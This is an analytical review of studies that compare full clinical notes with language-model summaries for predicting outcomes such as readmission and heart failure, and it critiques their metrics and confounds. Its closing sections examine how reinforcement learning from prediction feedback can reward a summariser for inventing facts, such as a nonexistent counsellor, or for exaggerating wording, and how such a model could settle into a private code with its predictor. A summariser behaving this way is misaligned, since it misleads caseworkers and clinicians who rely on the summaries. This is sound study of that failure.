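If length is the main problem, summaries should lose their advantage when the notes are short. Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DistillNote*, tested this with 64,734 hospital admission notes that averaged 412 words. They produced three kinds of summary:

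- A one-step summary came from a single prompt.
- A structured summary joined the answers to four prompts, about the main complaint, medical history, physical examination and social or family background.
- A distilled summary condensed the structured summary further.

They then fine-tuned three language models, two with 70 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, to determine whether the patient had heart failure. They trained each model separately on the full notes and on each kind of summary. The paper has two versions with opposite results, shown here as averages over the three models.

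| Input | Average words | First version: AUROC / AUPRC / F1 | Current version: AUROC / AUPRC / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.815 / 0.451 / 0.766 | 0.938 / 0.849 / 0.769 |
| One-step summary | 262 | 0.857 / 0.525 / 0.720 | 0.927 / 0.820 / 0.741 |
| Structured summary | 195 | 0.864 / 0.545 / 0.698 | 0.921 / 0.805 / 0.730 |
| Distilled summary | 87 | 0.854 / 0.541 / 0.682 | 0.900 / 0.784 / 0.714 |

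In the first version, all three kinds of summary scored higher than the full notes on AUROC and AUPRC. According to the abstract, distilled summaries improved AUPRC by up to 18.2%. In the current version, the full notes score highest on every measure, and scores fall steadily as the text gets shorter.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers changed how they ranked the patients. F1 depends only on the model's yes or no answers, whereas AUROC and AUPRC depend on the scores used to rank patients. With full notes, F1 was almost the same in both versions, but AUPRC nearly doubled.

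The first version's figures also suggest a faulty ranking. About 22% of the patients had heart failure. If F1 refers to those patients, a predictor with an F1 of 0.766 would have an AUPRC of at least 0.6 if it simply ranked every patient it flagged above every patient it did not. The reported average was 0.451, so the ranking was worse than one based only on the model's yes-or-no answers. The apparent benefit of summaries was therefore probably an artefact of the scoring. Even in the first version, the full notes had the higher F1.

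In the current results, predictions were less accurate with distilled summaries than with full notes. The predictors ranked a patient without heart failure above one who had it in 6.2% of pairs with full notes and in about 10% with summaries, an increase of roughly 60%. This loss is larger than it looks from the AUC, which fell from 0.938 to 0.900, but it may be acceptable to a hospital that needs short inputs.

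The most condensed summaries are 4.7 times shorter than the notes (87 words, down from 412), not about 20 times smaller as the paper states. The figure of 20 seems to come from the paper's "efficiency ratio", which is the percentage of text removed (79.0) divided by the percentage of AUROC lost (4.0), or 19.8.

Heart failure is also easier to predict from a summary because the notes may already name it. Each note keeps the patient's medical history and medications, and Oss Boll and colleagues describe no step that removes mentions of heart failure. The prompt for the structured summary specifically requires chronic conditions. If the notes mention "congestive heart failure", a summariser can give the predictor a strong clue just by copying the phrase. The task therefore tests whether a summary preserves a diagnosis more than whether it helps predict a future event. Summarising could do more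 harm when the outcome depends on small details scattered through the notes.

### Do better-rated summaries predict better?

Oss Boll and colleagues also had a language model, Phi-4, rate the summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance, absence of fabrication and usefulness for clinical decisions. Two clinicians compared pairs of summaries for 18 notes.

| Summary | Relevance | Freedom from fabrication | Usefulness | AUROC (current version) |
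|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 4.19 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 0.927 |
| Structured | 3.96 | 3.70 | 3.53 | 0.921 |
| Distilled | 3.99 | 3.92 | 3.53 | 0.900 |

Phi-4 gave one-step summaries the highest overall score, and predictors also performed best overall with them. Phi-4 rated distilled summaries slightly higher than structured ones for relevance and clearly higher for freedom from fabrication, but predictors performed worst with the distilled summaries. A short summary has fewer chances to state something false, but it also has less room for facts that a predictor needs. Phi-4 was partly evaluating its own output, since it had generated the one-step and structured summaries, although it gave the structured ones the lowest overall score.

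The clinicians also tended to prefer one-step summaries, choosing them over distilled summaries for relevance in nine of 12 comparisons and over structured summaries in eight of 12. None of these preferences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few comparisons. One clinician found it hard to judge accuracy because it meant constantly checking the summary against the note.

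One of the four prompts may explain the low fabrication score for structured summaries. It asked for a sentence on family history, living situation and substance use, and gave the example of a man who lives alone and drinks heavily. But the social history section in these notes averaged only 0.02 words, so it was nearly always empty. Requiring a sentence about an empty section is likely to make a summariser fabricate details.

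### An early comparison before surgery

An earlier study, *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication* (Chung, Fong and colleagues, 2024), found little difference between notes and summaries when the predictor had no training on the task. GPT-4 Turbo predicted eight outcomes zero-shot for patients about to have surgery at three Seattle hospitals, using either up to ten recent notes per patient or its own summaries of those notes.

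Summaries slightly improved predictions of hospital admission, unplanned admission and death in hospital. They slightly worsened predictions of intensive care admission, time in the recovery room, length of hospital stay and the patient's fitness for surgery on a standard six-point scale. The researchers suggest that summaries lose some useful information but help the model focus on the rest. They also cite evidence that models of the time gave most weight to the beginning and end of a prompt, which would make them more likely to miss facts in the middle of a long record.

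The fitness scores are consistent with that explanation. The researchers divided patients into three equal groups by the length of their notes and asked the model to reason step by step. For the longest notes, F1 was 0.46 with the notes and 0.50 with summaries. For the shortest, it was 0.44 with the notes and 0.42 with summaries. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, so they are only weak evidence that the benefit of a summary grows with the length of the record.

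Summaries had a clearer benefit in making room for worked examples. A typical patient's notes came to about 4,300 tokens, so 50 examples with full notes would have needed around 215,000 tokens, more than GPT-4 Turbo could accept, while 50 examples with summaries fitted. Summaries with 20 or 50 examples and step-by-step reasoning reached an F1 of 0.50 on the fitness scale, compared with 0.46 for full notes without examples. Newer models that accept a million tokens have room for 50 examples with full notes, so the advantage of summaries now has more to do with cost.

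Most of the study's other results are a poor guide to ordinary practice. The researchers balanced the data so that about half of the patients in the mortality test had died, although the real death rate was 0.3%. Every version of the prompt gave worse predictions of time in the recovery room than always guessing the average.

### When the notes are too long for the predictor

The best case for summaries comes from patients whose notes were too long to fit in the model's input. *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress*, from the hospital system NYU Langone, describes a study of 4,000 general medicine patients. The researchers wanted to predict at admission who would need short-term care and rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, so that staff could start looking for a place earlier.

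ChatGPT read each patient's admission note and wrote a "risk snapshot" covering seven factors, including the patient's living situation and ability to manage daily tasks. The snapshots were 94% shorter than the notes. The researchers trained nine other language models on either the notes or the snapshots of 3,000 patients and tested them on the remaining 1,000. NYU Langone reports that the models predicted more accurately from the snapshots than from the notes, and that the best one was right 88% of the time.

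Nearly all the full notes were too long for the nine models to process, so the comparison was mostly between a snapshot of the whole note and the part of the note that fit in the model. It shows that summarising a note can be better than cutting it short, which is useful to a hospital that has to use small models, but not that a snapshot is better than a full note that fits.

The researchers also gave the snapshots an advantage by designing them for this one prediction, much as Yoon and colleagues designed their summaries of psychiatric records to predict readmission. ChatGPT had also done the hard part of the reading. Since it could handle the full note, a tougher test would compare predictions from the snapshot with ChatGPT's own predictions from that note. If the two were equally accurate, the second model would be worth having only because it was cheaper or because the hospital could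 train it on local outcomes.

The 88% accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. About 15% of NYU Langone's inpatients go to a skilled nursing facility, so if the test patients were typical, predicting that nobody would go to one would be right about 85% of the time. With 1,000 test patients, the margin of error on the 88% is about two percentage points. The model probably did better than the baseline, but its accuracy doesn't show how often it missed patients who needed a facility.

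Some of those patients may have been easy to identify. The most predictive terms in the analysis were "nursing home" and "SAR". A patient who already lives in a nursing home is likely to return to one, so the note may nearly reveal the outcome, as a heart failure patient's medical history can. "Weakness", "fall" and "dementia" were also highly predictive, but they indicate the outcome less directly.

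Nurse case managers read the snapshots without seeing the model's predictions. They were 13.5 times more likely to flag a patient as needing nursing care when the model had given that patient a high risk score. The nurses and the model drew similar conclusions from the same snapshots, but their agreement doesn't show that the snapshots were accurate and complete. If ChatGPT had left out a daughter who could care for the patient at home, both would have been misled.

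NYU Langone has since added the tool to its record system as an option for doctors. Each prediction expires after five days because an admission note soon goes out of date. The next version also uses notes from the emergency department, physical therapists and wound care nurses, which the team says makes it more accurate. The added notes will also mean more text to condense.

### Do long-context models remove the need to summarise?

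Newer language models can read far more than 512 tokens, and some do well without any training on the task. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 generative language models with five BERT-style models on hospital notes. One test was predicting death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours. DeepSeek-R1, used zero-shot, had an AUROC of 0.908, and GPT-5 had 0.898. The best BERT-style model had 0.880 after fine-tuning.

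The newer models had the advantage of longer inputs, up to 8,192 tokens compared with 512 for the BERT-style models. The test was also small, with 200 patients and only 20 deaths, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way. The newer models' lead on this task could therefore be due to chance, although Zhu and colleagues write that they "decisively outperform" the older ones. The finding most relevant to summaries is that a model with no local training could predict well from unprocessed notes. Summaries might have improved those predictions further, but the study did not test them.

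But more text did not always help. Zhu and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days. Its AUROC was 0.863 with the discharge summary alone, 0.657 with the structured record alone and 0.738 with both. An ideal reader would never do worse with both than with the summary alone, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. The drop is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 200 patients.

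Changing the order and format of the two sources made a difference but often did not close the gap. Zhu and colleagues conclude that clinical experts still need to decide which facts matter for an outcome and how to summarise them. Even when the whole record fits in a model's input, the model can give too much weight to the wrong part.

Skipping the summary does not prevent hallucinations either. Clinicians reviewed the explanations that the best models gave for 100 predictions, some based on notes and some on structured records. Of the explanations for 60 patients whom a model had wrongly marked as high risk, 28.3% contained claims that were missing from the record or contradicted it. In a single-model pipeline, these errors happen inside the predictor rather than in a summary that somebody could inspect.

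Some records are too long even for models that accept a million tokens. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has that limit, to predict whether liver transplant patients would survive for five years. When a patient's record exceeded the limit, the researchers had to keep only the most recent notes. In a separate sample of 1,000 patients, charts averaged roughly 470,000 tokens. At the list prices the researchers collected in September 2026, processing a chart of that length once would cost about $0.35 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $4.70 with GPT-6 Astra.

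Although the summariser also has to read the chart, a hospital can use one summary for many predictions and update it when new notes arrive instead of starting again. Long-context models reduce the need for summaries to fit notes into a prompt, but reusing a summary still avoids rereading the chart for each prediction.

### Removing repeated text instead

Much of a long chart is repetition, so a hospital can shorten it by removing repeats, without using a language model to rewrite it. Estimates of how much text repeats depend on what researchers compare. Steinkamp and colleagues searched each patient's whole record and estimated that half the text was repeated. *CARE* (2026) looked only within single hospital admissions. It found that 19.9% of sentences nearly matched an earlier one, and that 484 of 500 admissions had at least one such repeat.

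*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* describes TRACE, a tool that deletes copied text and template wording from clinical notes. Many hospital record systems log which template or earlier note a clinician used. TRACE compares the new note with those sources and removes matching passages of at least 50 characters. Without a log, it treats a passage that appears in more than five patients' notes as template text. It deletes template text completely but keeps the first copy of anything that repeats within one patient's record.

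In the sample of 1,000 patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text. Two doctors checked some of the passages it had classified as templates and judged that clinicians had written at most 6.6% of that text themselves. The researchers then compared predictions from the original and shortened notes.

| Outcome | Text removed | AUROC, original notes | AUROC, shortened notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding after childbirth | 31% | 0.747 | 0.751 |
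| Readmission, Stanford | 30% | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Readmission, Boston | 12% | 0.712 | 0.708 |

The predictions were almost unchanged. The researchers decided to accept an AUROC loss of up to 0.05 only after seeing initial results, which would normally weaken such a claim. This matters little here because the 95% confidence intervals rule out a loss of more than 0.015 on any of the three tasks.

Shortening the notes changed which patients the predictor flagged. For readmission, it found more of the patients who returned but raised more false alarms. For bleeding after childbirth, it found fewer of the patients who bled and raised fewer false alarms. A hospital that switched to shortened notes would therefore have to reset the risk score at which staff receive an alert.

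These results suggest that repetition wastes money more than it harms predictions, at least when the predictor reads a lot of text. The predictors in these three tests read the latest 32,000 tokens. A model that reads only 512 might benefit more from having the repetition removed.

Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, did find a benefit with ClinicalBERT, a BERT-style model for medical text. Their system recommends ventilator settings for intensive care patients every four hours. One version split each new note into sentences repeated from recent notes and new sentences, then turned each group into its own set of numbers. This version's recommendations scored better than those based on unprocessed notes or on structured data alone, under four methods of estimating the benefit to patients.

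That is weaker support for deleting text than the title suggests. The system kept the repeated sentences and only separated them from the new ones, so the improvement may have come from identifying which facts were new. Giving the system two sets of numbers instead of one could also explain some of the improvement. The study also estimated how well the recommended treatments would have worked, not how accurately a model could predict an outcome.

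The data-processing inequality applies to deletion as well as summarising, and deleting copies can lose information because repetition can be informative. A doctor who copies a problem forward every day may be signalling that it is still active. TRACE keeps only the first copy, so a predictor given only the latest notes could miss an old problem that is still current. Teresa's second recorded refusal of shelter may be a copy. At 44 characters it is too short for TRACE to delete, but TRACE would delete a longer repeated entry even if she really had refused twice. Still, deletion can't turn "might want housing" into "wants her own housing", because it leaves the remaining sentences as they were written.

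### When to use notes and when to use a summary

Full notes are a better choice than summaries when the predictor can read them all and has either strong general abilities or many past cases to learn from. The clearest evidence comes from the current DistillNote results, in which all three predictors were trained on tens of thousands of notes and did worse with every kind of summary than with the full notes. The advantage of full notes should be larger when the outcome depends on details that a summariser is likely to leave out.

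A summary is more likely to outperform the notes when the notes exceed the predictor's input limit, when there are few past cases, or when the summariser is much better than the predictor at interpreting text. The NYU Langone study met the first and last conditions, and its 3,000 training patients were few compared with DistillNote's 46,702 training notes, so it cannot show which condition mattered most. If the notes are too long mainly because of repetition, deleting the repeated text is a safer first step because it does not reword anything.

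Length is a weaker reason to summarise for many social services than for hospitals. The average family's file at the Canadian child welfare agency was about 18,000 words (around 25,000 tokens), which fits easily in current long-context models. Summarising Teresa's six notes only shortened them from 75 words to 50, and the summary omits her hospital stay and adds a counsellor who may not exist.

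## Does it help to write the summary for the prediction?

A generic summary keeps what seems important, which may not be what helps predict the outcome. A developer can tailor the summary to the prediction by telling the summariser what to look for, asking it set questions, asking it for forecasts, or training it to improve the predictor's performance. Instructions alone have had small and inconsistent effects. Training has produced clearer gains, but it rewards any sentence that improves the prediction, even if the sentence is false.

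### Telling the summariser what to look for

The simplest way to tailor a summary to a prediction is to tell the model what the summary will be used for. *Query-Guided Self-Supervised Summarization of Nursing Notes* (Gao, Moen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on 100 hospital nursing notes. For predicting readmission, F1 was 0.835 when the prompt included the purpose and 0.846 with the ordinary prompt. For classifying diagnoses, the scores were 0.211 and 0.234. With 100 notes, these differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests a benefit.

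Yoon and colleagues gave much more detailed instructions. They had 23,978 discharge notes for adults with mood or psychotic disorders at four hospitals in one US health system. A small language model, Mistral 7B, summarised every note in three ways:

- The plain prompt asked for a paragraph about the hospital stay.
- The risk-factor prompt listed eight areas that psychiatric experts considered important, including mood, substance use, relationships and work. It asked which were present and whether each was positive, negative or neutral.
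- The timeline prompt asked for a brief dated list of major events, including those before admission.

The researchers then fine-tuned BiomedBERT, a BERT-style medical model, to predict from a summary whether the patient would return within 30 days.

To find out whether the three kinds of summary carried different signals, they compared how the resulting predictors ranked the same patients. Take every possible pair of patients. Two predictors either agree or disagree about which patient in the pair is at higher risk. If they agree on *P* pairs and disagree on *Q*, and there are no ties, Kendall's tau and the distance based on it are

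τ = (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*)

*d* = (1 − τ) / 2

The distance *d* is the share of patient pairs that the two predictors rank in opposite order. If one predictor ranks four patients A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, only the order of B and C differs. That is one pair out of six, so τ is 0.67 and *d* is 0.17. The distance ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed rankings.

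Even predictors trained on the same summaries differ a little, because training involves random choices. To control for this, Yoon and colleagues trained five predictors on each kind of summary and measured the distances among those five. Predictors trained on different kinds of summary were further apart than those trained on the same kind, which suggests that the prompts drew out different information.

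The control has two weaknesses, though. The formula in the paper includes each predictor's distance from itself, which is always zero. With five predictors, this makes the control 20% too small, so part of the difference may be an artefact. The control also used the same text each time. A second set of plain summaries with the same facts in different words might have changed the rankings too.

The table shows how well each kind of summary predicted readmission. The full notes were too long for BiomedBERT, so the researchers gave them to a simpler predictor based on word counts.

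| Hospital | Notes | Full note (word counts) | Plain | Risk factors | Timeline | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean | 8,559 | 0.577 | 0.605 | 0.519 | 0.579 | 0.601 |
| MGH | 12,842 | 0.592 | 0.648 | 0.589 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| BWH | 1,448 | 0.542 | 0.540 | 0.517 | 0.568 | 0.594 |
| FH | 1,129 | 0.575 | 0.480 | 0.491 | 0.535 | 0.535 |

All of these AUROCs are low. Even the best predictor, at 0.667, ranked a patient who returned below one who did not in a third of such pairs. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, its F1 for patients who returned was 0.40, lower than the score of about 0.46 that flagging every patient would have produced.

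The risk-factor prompt, which drew most on expert knowledge, did worst at three of the four hospitals, and at all four with the word-count predictor. This may be because most psychiatric inpatients have a negative entry for mood or thought content, so the labels don't distinguish between them. The list also leaves out information that may matter more. Yoon and colleagues mention medications, trauma history and other illnesses. The prompt also didn't ask about earlier admissions, which a timeline would tend to include. Experts may know which areas matter without knowing which details in a note predict whether a patient will return.

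For the last column, the researchers trained one predictor on all three kinds of summary and averaged its three predictions for each patient. At MGH this raised AUROC from 0.648 with plain summaries to 0.667. That gain is smaller than the variation between training runs, but averaging also helped at BWH. With Clinical Longformer, a model that can read longer texts, averaging beat each kind of summary used alone at the three larger hospitals, so the gain there is probably real.

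The gain may not come from the different aspects, however. Yoon and colleagues compared this predictor with ones that used one summary per note, so it had three times as many training examples. It also averaged several predictions, which often reduces random error. A fairer comparison would give the other predictors three plain summaries of each note, worded differently.

At FH, the smallest hospital, the full note did better than any summary or combination of summaries. The test there covered only 242 notes, so each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.09, and the full note's 0.575 is not clearly better than guessing. Still, there is no sign that summaries helped at FH, where a shorter text should have been most useful because the hospital had the fewest training cases.

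### Asking set questions

Fixed questions control the content more tightly than a list of topics, because the summariser has to answer the same questions about every patient. The answers can then become columns in a conventional model, as Anderson and colleagues did in a study of 14,011 heart patients. They began with detailed questions about each organ system but found that three broad ratings predicted outcomes just as well.

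Two of those ratings, for risk of death and risk of readmission, were GPT-4o-mini's own forecasts. By itself, the death rating predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.82, almost as high as the 0.829 from 70 columns of structured data. The language model had therefore done most of the predicting, and the regression mainly converted its ratings into probabilities that fitted this group of patients.

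The ratings helped most in identifying the patients at highest risk of death. Of the 2.5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 58% died within a year when the model used structured data alone, and 78% when it also used the ratings. For readmission, the ratings raised AUROC from 0.666 to 0.720, but the share of the top 2.5% who returned within 90 days fell from 21% to 17%. That is only about four patients, but a hospital that could offer follow-up care to just a few people would have gained nothing from the higher AUROC.

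Anderson and colleagues checked what the ratings had added by reading the notes of patients whose predicted risk of death changed most. Where risk had risen, the notes discussed stopping treatment, palliative care or a refusal of invasive treatment. Where it had fallen, the patient had often come through a major operation well. The structured data lacked these important facts. But a note about palliative care also shows that the clinicians already expected the patient to die, so they would learn little from a high risk score.

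A rating, such as a patient's risk of 70 out of 100 or Teresa's likelihood of being housed, is hard to check because no entry in the notes records it. Answers to factual questions are easier to check. A caseworker could confirm in seconds whether Teresa has signed a housing application by reading the entry for 23 April.

Factual questions can make predictions less accurate, though. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes a system that turns clinical notes into answers to a list of questions and fine-tunes a language model on the answers. This gave developers more control over what the predictor used, but often made its predictions worse. Between 40% and 50% of the answers were "N/A", depending on the model that wrote them. Any fixed list will include questions about things that many notes never mention. Like a gap in case notes, "N/A" may mean that the patient doesn't have the problem or that nobody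 asked.

A better choice of questions may recover some of the loss. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes SNOW, a system in which several language-model agents propose features, extract them from the notes and check the results. Its features gave an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.771 for features clinicians extracted by hand and 0.691 without the notes. The spread around these figures was wide (0.036 to 0.079), so the ordering is uncertain, but SNOW came close to the clinicians' result without their help.

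Features written by a model can also pick up signals that a developer would not want. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested such features on data other than case notes. Adding ten of them to a table raised the score from 0.761 to 0.837 on one dataset and from 0.854 to 0.932 on another. In one case, the most influential feature was a rating of the spelling and capitalisation in a title. A similar feature in case notes would describe the worker who typed the entry, not the client, though a developer could at least see this from the column's name.

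### Asking for likely complications

Some developers ask the language model to include forecasts in its summary. In 2024, Choudhuri, Polgreen and colleagues tested this on 2,840 intensive care stays in *Summarizing Clinical Notes using LLMs for ICU Bounceback and Length-of-Stay Prediction*. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 summarised each doctor's progress note and listed complications that might follow, such as sepsis or kidney failure. Clinical Longformer turned each summary into an embedding. A small neural network then processed the embeddings in date order, combined them with the structured record, and predicted whether the patient would return to intensive care during the same hospital stay.

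| Input to the predictor | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Structured record only | 0.625 | 0.095 |
| Record and original notes | 0.661 | 0.104 |
| Record and summaries, Llama 3 | 0.698 | 0.117 |
| Record and summaries, MedLlama | 0.662 | 0.109 |
| Record and summaries, Llama 3 Meerkat | 0.708 | 0.119 |

MedLlama and Meerkat are versions of Llama 3 with extra medical training. One of them gave the best results and the other barely improved on the notes, so medical training did not reliably help.

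Only 137 stays were followed by a return to intensive care. (The table of case counts swaps its labels, but the text makes clear that returns were rare.) Even if the test had included all 137, each AUROC would have a margin of error of about 0.05, as large as the biggest gain over the notes. When Choudhuri and colleagues predicted length of stay instead, the summaries raised AUPRC, but F1 hardly changed.

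The comparison also put the original notes at a disadvantage, because the researchers deleted every number from the text before creating the embeddings. Progress notes are full of numbers, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and these are often the only evidence that an organ is failing. Llama 3 read the notes with the numbers still in place, so it could turn a high creatinine level into the words "renal failure", which the deletion didn't remove. The preprint's appendix describes the notes version as the same pipeline with the original text in place of the summaries, so the numbers were deleted there too. Some of the summaries' advantage may therefore come from putting numbers into words.

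The forecasts could also have helped by bringing in general medical knowledge, such as which patients tend to develop kidney failure, although they add no new facts about the patient. A small predictor with at most 137 examples of a return to intensive care could not learn this on its own.

In an example in the appendix, Llama 3 listed respiratory failure, kidney failure and digestive complications as possible problems for a patient whose note mentioned no future complications. The patient left intensive care and returned about three weeks later with respiratory distress. Choudhuri and colleagues also count a positive urine test as possible support for the kidney forecast, although such a test more often suggests an infection. One case is weak evidence, and respiratory and kidney failure are so common in intensive care that a model that listed them for every patient would often be right.

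When a summary mixes forecasts with facts, a forecast can be mistaken for a fact. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by giving each rating its own column. "Kidney failure is possible" is a reasonable forecast, but "kidney failure" is a fabrication if the patient's kidneys are fine. The cleaning step deleted common words and punctuation, which would have removed much of the wording that distinguishes forecasts from facts. Many standard lists of common words also include "no" and "not". If the researchers used such a list, "no pneumonia" became "pneumonia" in both the notes and the summaries.

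Nobody checked how often the summaries were wrong. Choudhuri and colleagues had too many to check individually, so they compared the medical terms in each patient's notes and summaries. Only about 14% of the terms that appeared in either text appeared in both. Some of the mismatch is expected, since a summary leaves most terms out and the forecasts add new ones, but fabrications would also reduce the overlap. Testing the summaries with and without the list of complications would have shown how much of the gain came from the forecasts.

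### Training the summariser on the prediction

With all the methods so far, the developer has to guess which information will help prediction. Developers can instead train the summariser using feedback from the predictor. Gao and colleagues did this without showing the summariser any outcomes. They first trained a predictor to estimate readmission and diagnoses from nursing notes, then kept it fixed. They then trained the summariser to bring the predictions from each summary closer to those from the full note. A penalty on length stopped the summariser from copying the whole note.

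Training the summariser for the prediction worked better than naming the purpose in a prompt. F1 for readmitted patients was 0.111 with summaries from BART, the starting model. Training raised it to 0.172, compared with 0.197 from the full notes. Summarisers also did best on the task they were trained for. One trained only on readmission scored 0.182 for readmission, while one trained only on diagnoses scored 0.134. But GPT-4, with an ordinary prompt and no such training, scored 0.215. A hospital that can use a large model may therefore benefit more from a better general-purpose summariser than from a small one trained for the task.

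Matching the predictor's answers also copies its mistakes. An alternative is to reward summaries that lead to correct predictions. *RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) calls this reinforcement learning from prediction feedback. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The summariser in this study condensed people's histories of films, books or places. A second model, which stayed fixed, used each summary to choose the person's next item from four options, and the summariser earned a reward when the choice was correct.

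Predictions of the next item from the summaries were 13.4% better than before training and 12.4% better than those from the full histories, with 74% less text. The trained summaries also improved results on 16 of 19 tests with other tasks or datasets. But a larger model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned directly on the original task reached 94% accuracy, although it failed completely at other tasks. Training a summariser therefore makes most sense when people or several models will use the summaries. For a single prediction task, it may be better to train the predictor.

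### How RASPER rewards a summary

*RASPER* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to hospital discharge notes. It used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, as both summariser and predictor. The predictor reads summaries of the patient's earlier visits, most recent first, and a numerical representation of the diagnosis, procedure and medication codes. Training has three stages.

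1. **Imitation.** GPT-5.4 mini writes a summary of each discharge note, and the small summariser learns to reproduce these summaries. The researchers added this supervised start because reinforcement learning can be unstable when it begins with a model that has not been adapted to the task. Wu and colleagues had trained their summariser without one.
2. **Warm-up.** The predictor trains on the summaries and codes for 20 passes through the data. After each pass, the software records the predictor's loss for every patient. Loss is a measure of error, here the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true outcome.
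3. **Feedback.** The summariser writes new summaries, and the software calculates a reward for each patient from the predictor's new loss.

The reward is

*r* = *L*₅ − *L*

where *L* is the new loss and *L*₅ is the average of that patient's five lowest losses during the warm-up. Suppose a patient did return to hospital and the predictor's five best attempts gave this a probability of about 0.60, a loss of 0.51. If a new summary raises the probability to 0.70, the loss falls to 0.36 and the reward is 0.15. If the probability drops to 0.50, the loss is 0.69 and the reward is −0.18.

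Comparing each patient's new loss with their own past losses matters because some outcomes are much easier to predict than others. A reward based on the new loss alone would be high for patients whose outcomes are easy to predict, however badly their notes were summarised. The software then rescales the rewards within each batch of patients, so a summary counts as good only if its reward is above the batch average.

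Every summary for a patient gets the same reward, even though only one sentence may have affected the prediction. A second part of the model estimates the reward to expect at each word, which makes the feedback less noisy but doesn't identify the useful sentence. The model has to learn which sentences help by training on thousands of patients.

Two restraints keep the summariser from changing too much. One limits how far any single update can shift the probability of a word. The other is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the summariser, saved after the imitation stage. The penalty grows when the current version gives a word a much higher probability than the frozen copy does. Without this penalty, the summariser could end up writing strings of words that help the predictor but make no sense to a reader.

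Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues tested RASPER on two public databases from the same Boston hospital, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The table shows AUROC for predicting readmission from the codes and different versions of the text.

| Text given to the predictor | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0.674 | 0.691 |
| Summaries by GPT-5.4 mini | 0.689 | 0.708 |
| Summaries by the small model after imitation only | 0.684 | 0.701 |
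| Summaries by the small model after feedback | 0.704 | 0.725 |

On MIMIC-IV, generic summaries improved on the original notes by 0.017, and the trained summariser added another 0.017. The small model was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 mini when it only imitated that model, but better after the feedback stage. The ranking was the same in both databases and on a second task, predicting which medications a patient would receive. With about 4,800 test patients in MIMIC-IV, the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence so far that writing a summary for the prediction helps, though the gain is modest.

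Three features of the study may make the results look better than they would be in a hospital. The researchers chose the training settings that performed best, but describe only a training set and a test set. If they used the test patients to choose the settings, the scores are too high, and the full system probably benefited most. They also limited a patient's combined summaries to 512 tokens and do not specify a limit for the original notes. If the same limit applied, the predictor received only a fragment of those notes. Finally, they excluded patients with only one recorded visit. A hospital could not do this because it doesn't know in advance who will come back.

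The method also needs many past outcomes. RASPER was trained on about 11,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, whereas the outreach audit had 471 clients. A charity of that size would have too few examples to train a summariser this way, so set questions would be more practical.

### Can a false sentence earn a reward?

The main objection to prediction feedback is that the reward depends only on the predictor's answer and the real outcome, not on whether the summary is true. Suppose Teresa is one of the training cases and finds housing. If the sentence about a substance use counsellor leads the predictor to estimate a higher chance that she will, the summariser earns a higher reward and becomes more likely to write such sentences, even though the notes mention no counsellor.

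If the summariser invented counsellors at random, the rewards would cancel out over many clients. But a false sentence can improve predictions if it appears in a regular pattern. For example, the summariser might start to mention a counsellor whenever a client has kept several appointments. Clients who keep appointments may be more likely to find housing, so the predictor would learn to treat the mention as a good sign. Its predictions would improve, even for new clients, because the false sentence would show which clients had kept their appointments. A caseworker who read the summary would still wrongly believe that the client had a counsellor.

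Feedback can also lead the summariser to exaggerate. "Wants her own housing" is likely to raise Teresa's predicted chance of finding housing by more than "might want housing" does. If most clients with a tentative interest do find housing, the stronger wording will get better feedback on average, and the summariser will learn to drop the "might".

Wu and colleagues argue instead that the reward encourages truth indirectly, because a summary has to be factually consistent to support accurate predictions. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare summaries from before and after training, and it rated the trained ones as more factual in 61% to 78% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Results were mixed against a summariser trained on feedback from a model that judged accuracy and quality directly. The summariser trained on prediction feedback won 63% of factuality comparisons for films, 50% for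 places and 40% for books. The researchers still saw occasional hallucinations after training.

Their argument is stronger for their own system than for RASPER. Their predictor was a general language model that stayed fixed, so "counsellor" kept its ordinary meaning throughout. The summaries also improved the predictions of a different model that wasn't used in training, which makes a private code unlikely. In RASPER, the predictor keeps learning while the summariser changes, so the two can adapt to each other. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues tried other language models, but trained a new summariser and predictor together each time. A simple test for a code would be to give the finished summaries to a predictor that wasn't trained with the summariser.

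RASPER's penalty for drifting offers only limited protection against factual errors, because it compares the summariser's wording with that of the frozen copy, not with the notes. If the frozen copy already tends to invent a counsellor, the summariser can repeat the error without penalty. Small changes also incur little penalty, even though removing a single "no" or "might" can reverse or exaggerate a fact. When the probability of a word rises tenfold, the penalty for that word is about 0.05, while the rescaled reward can be as high as 2.

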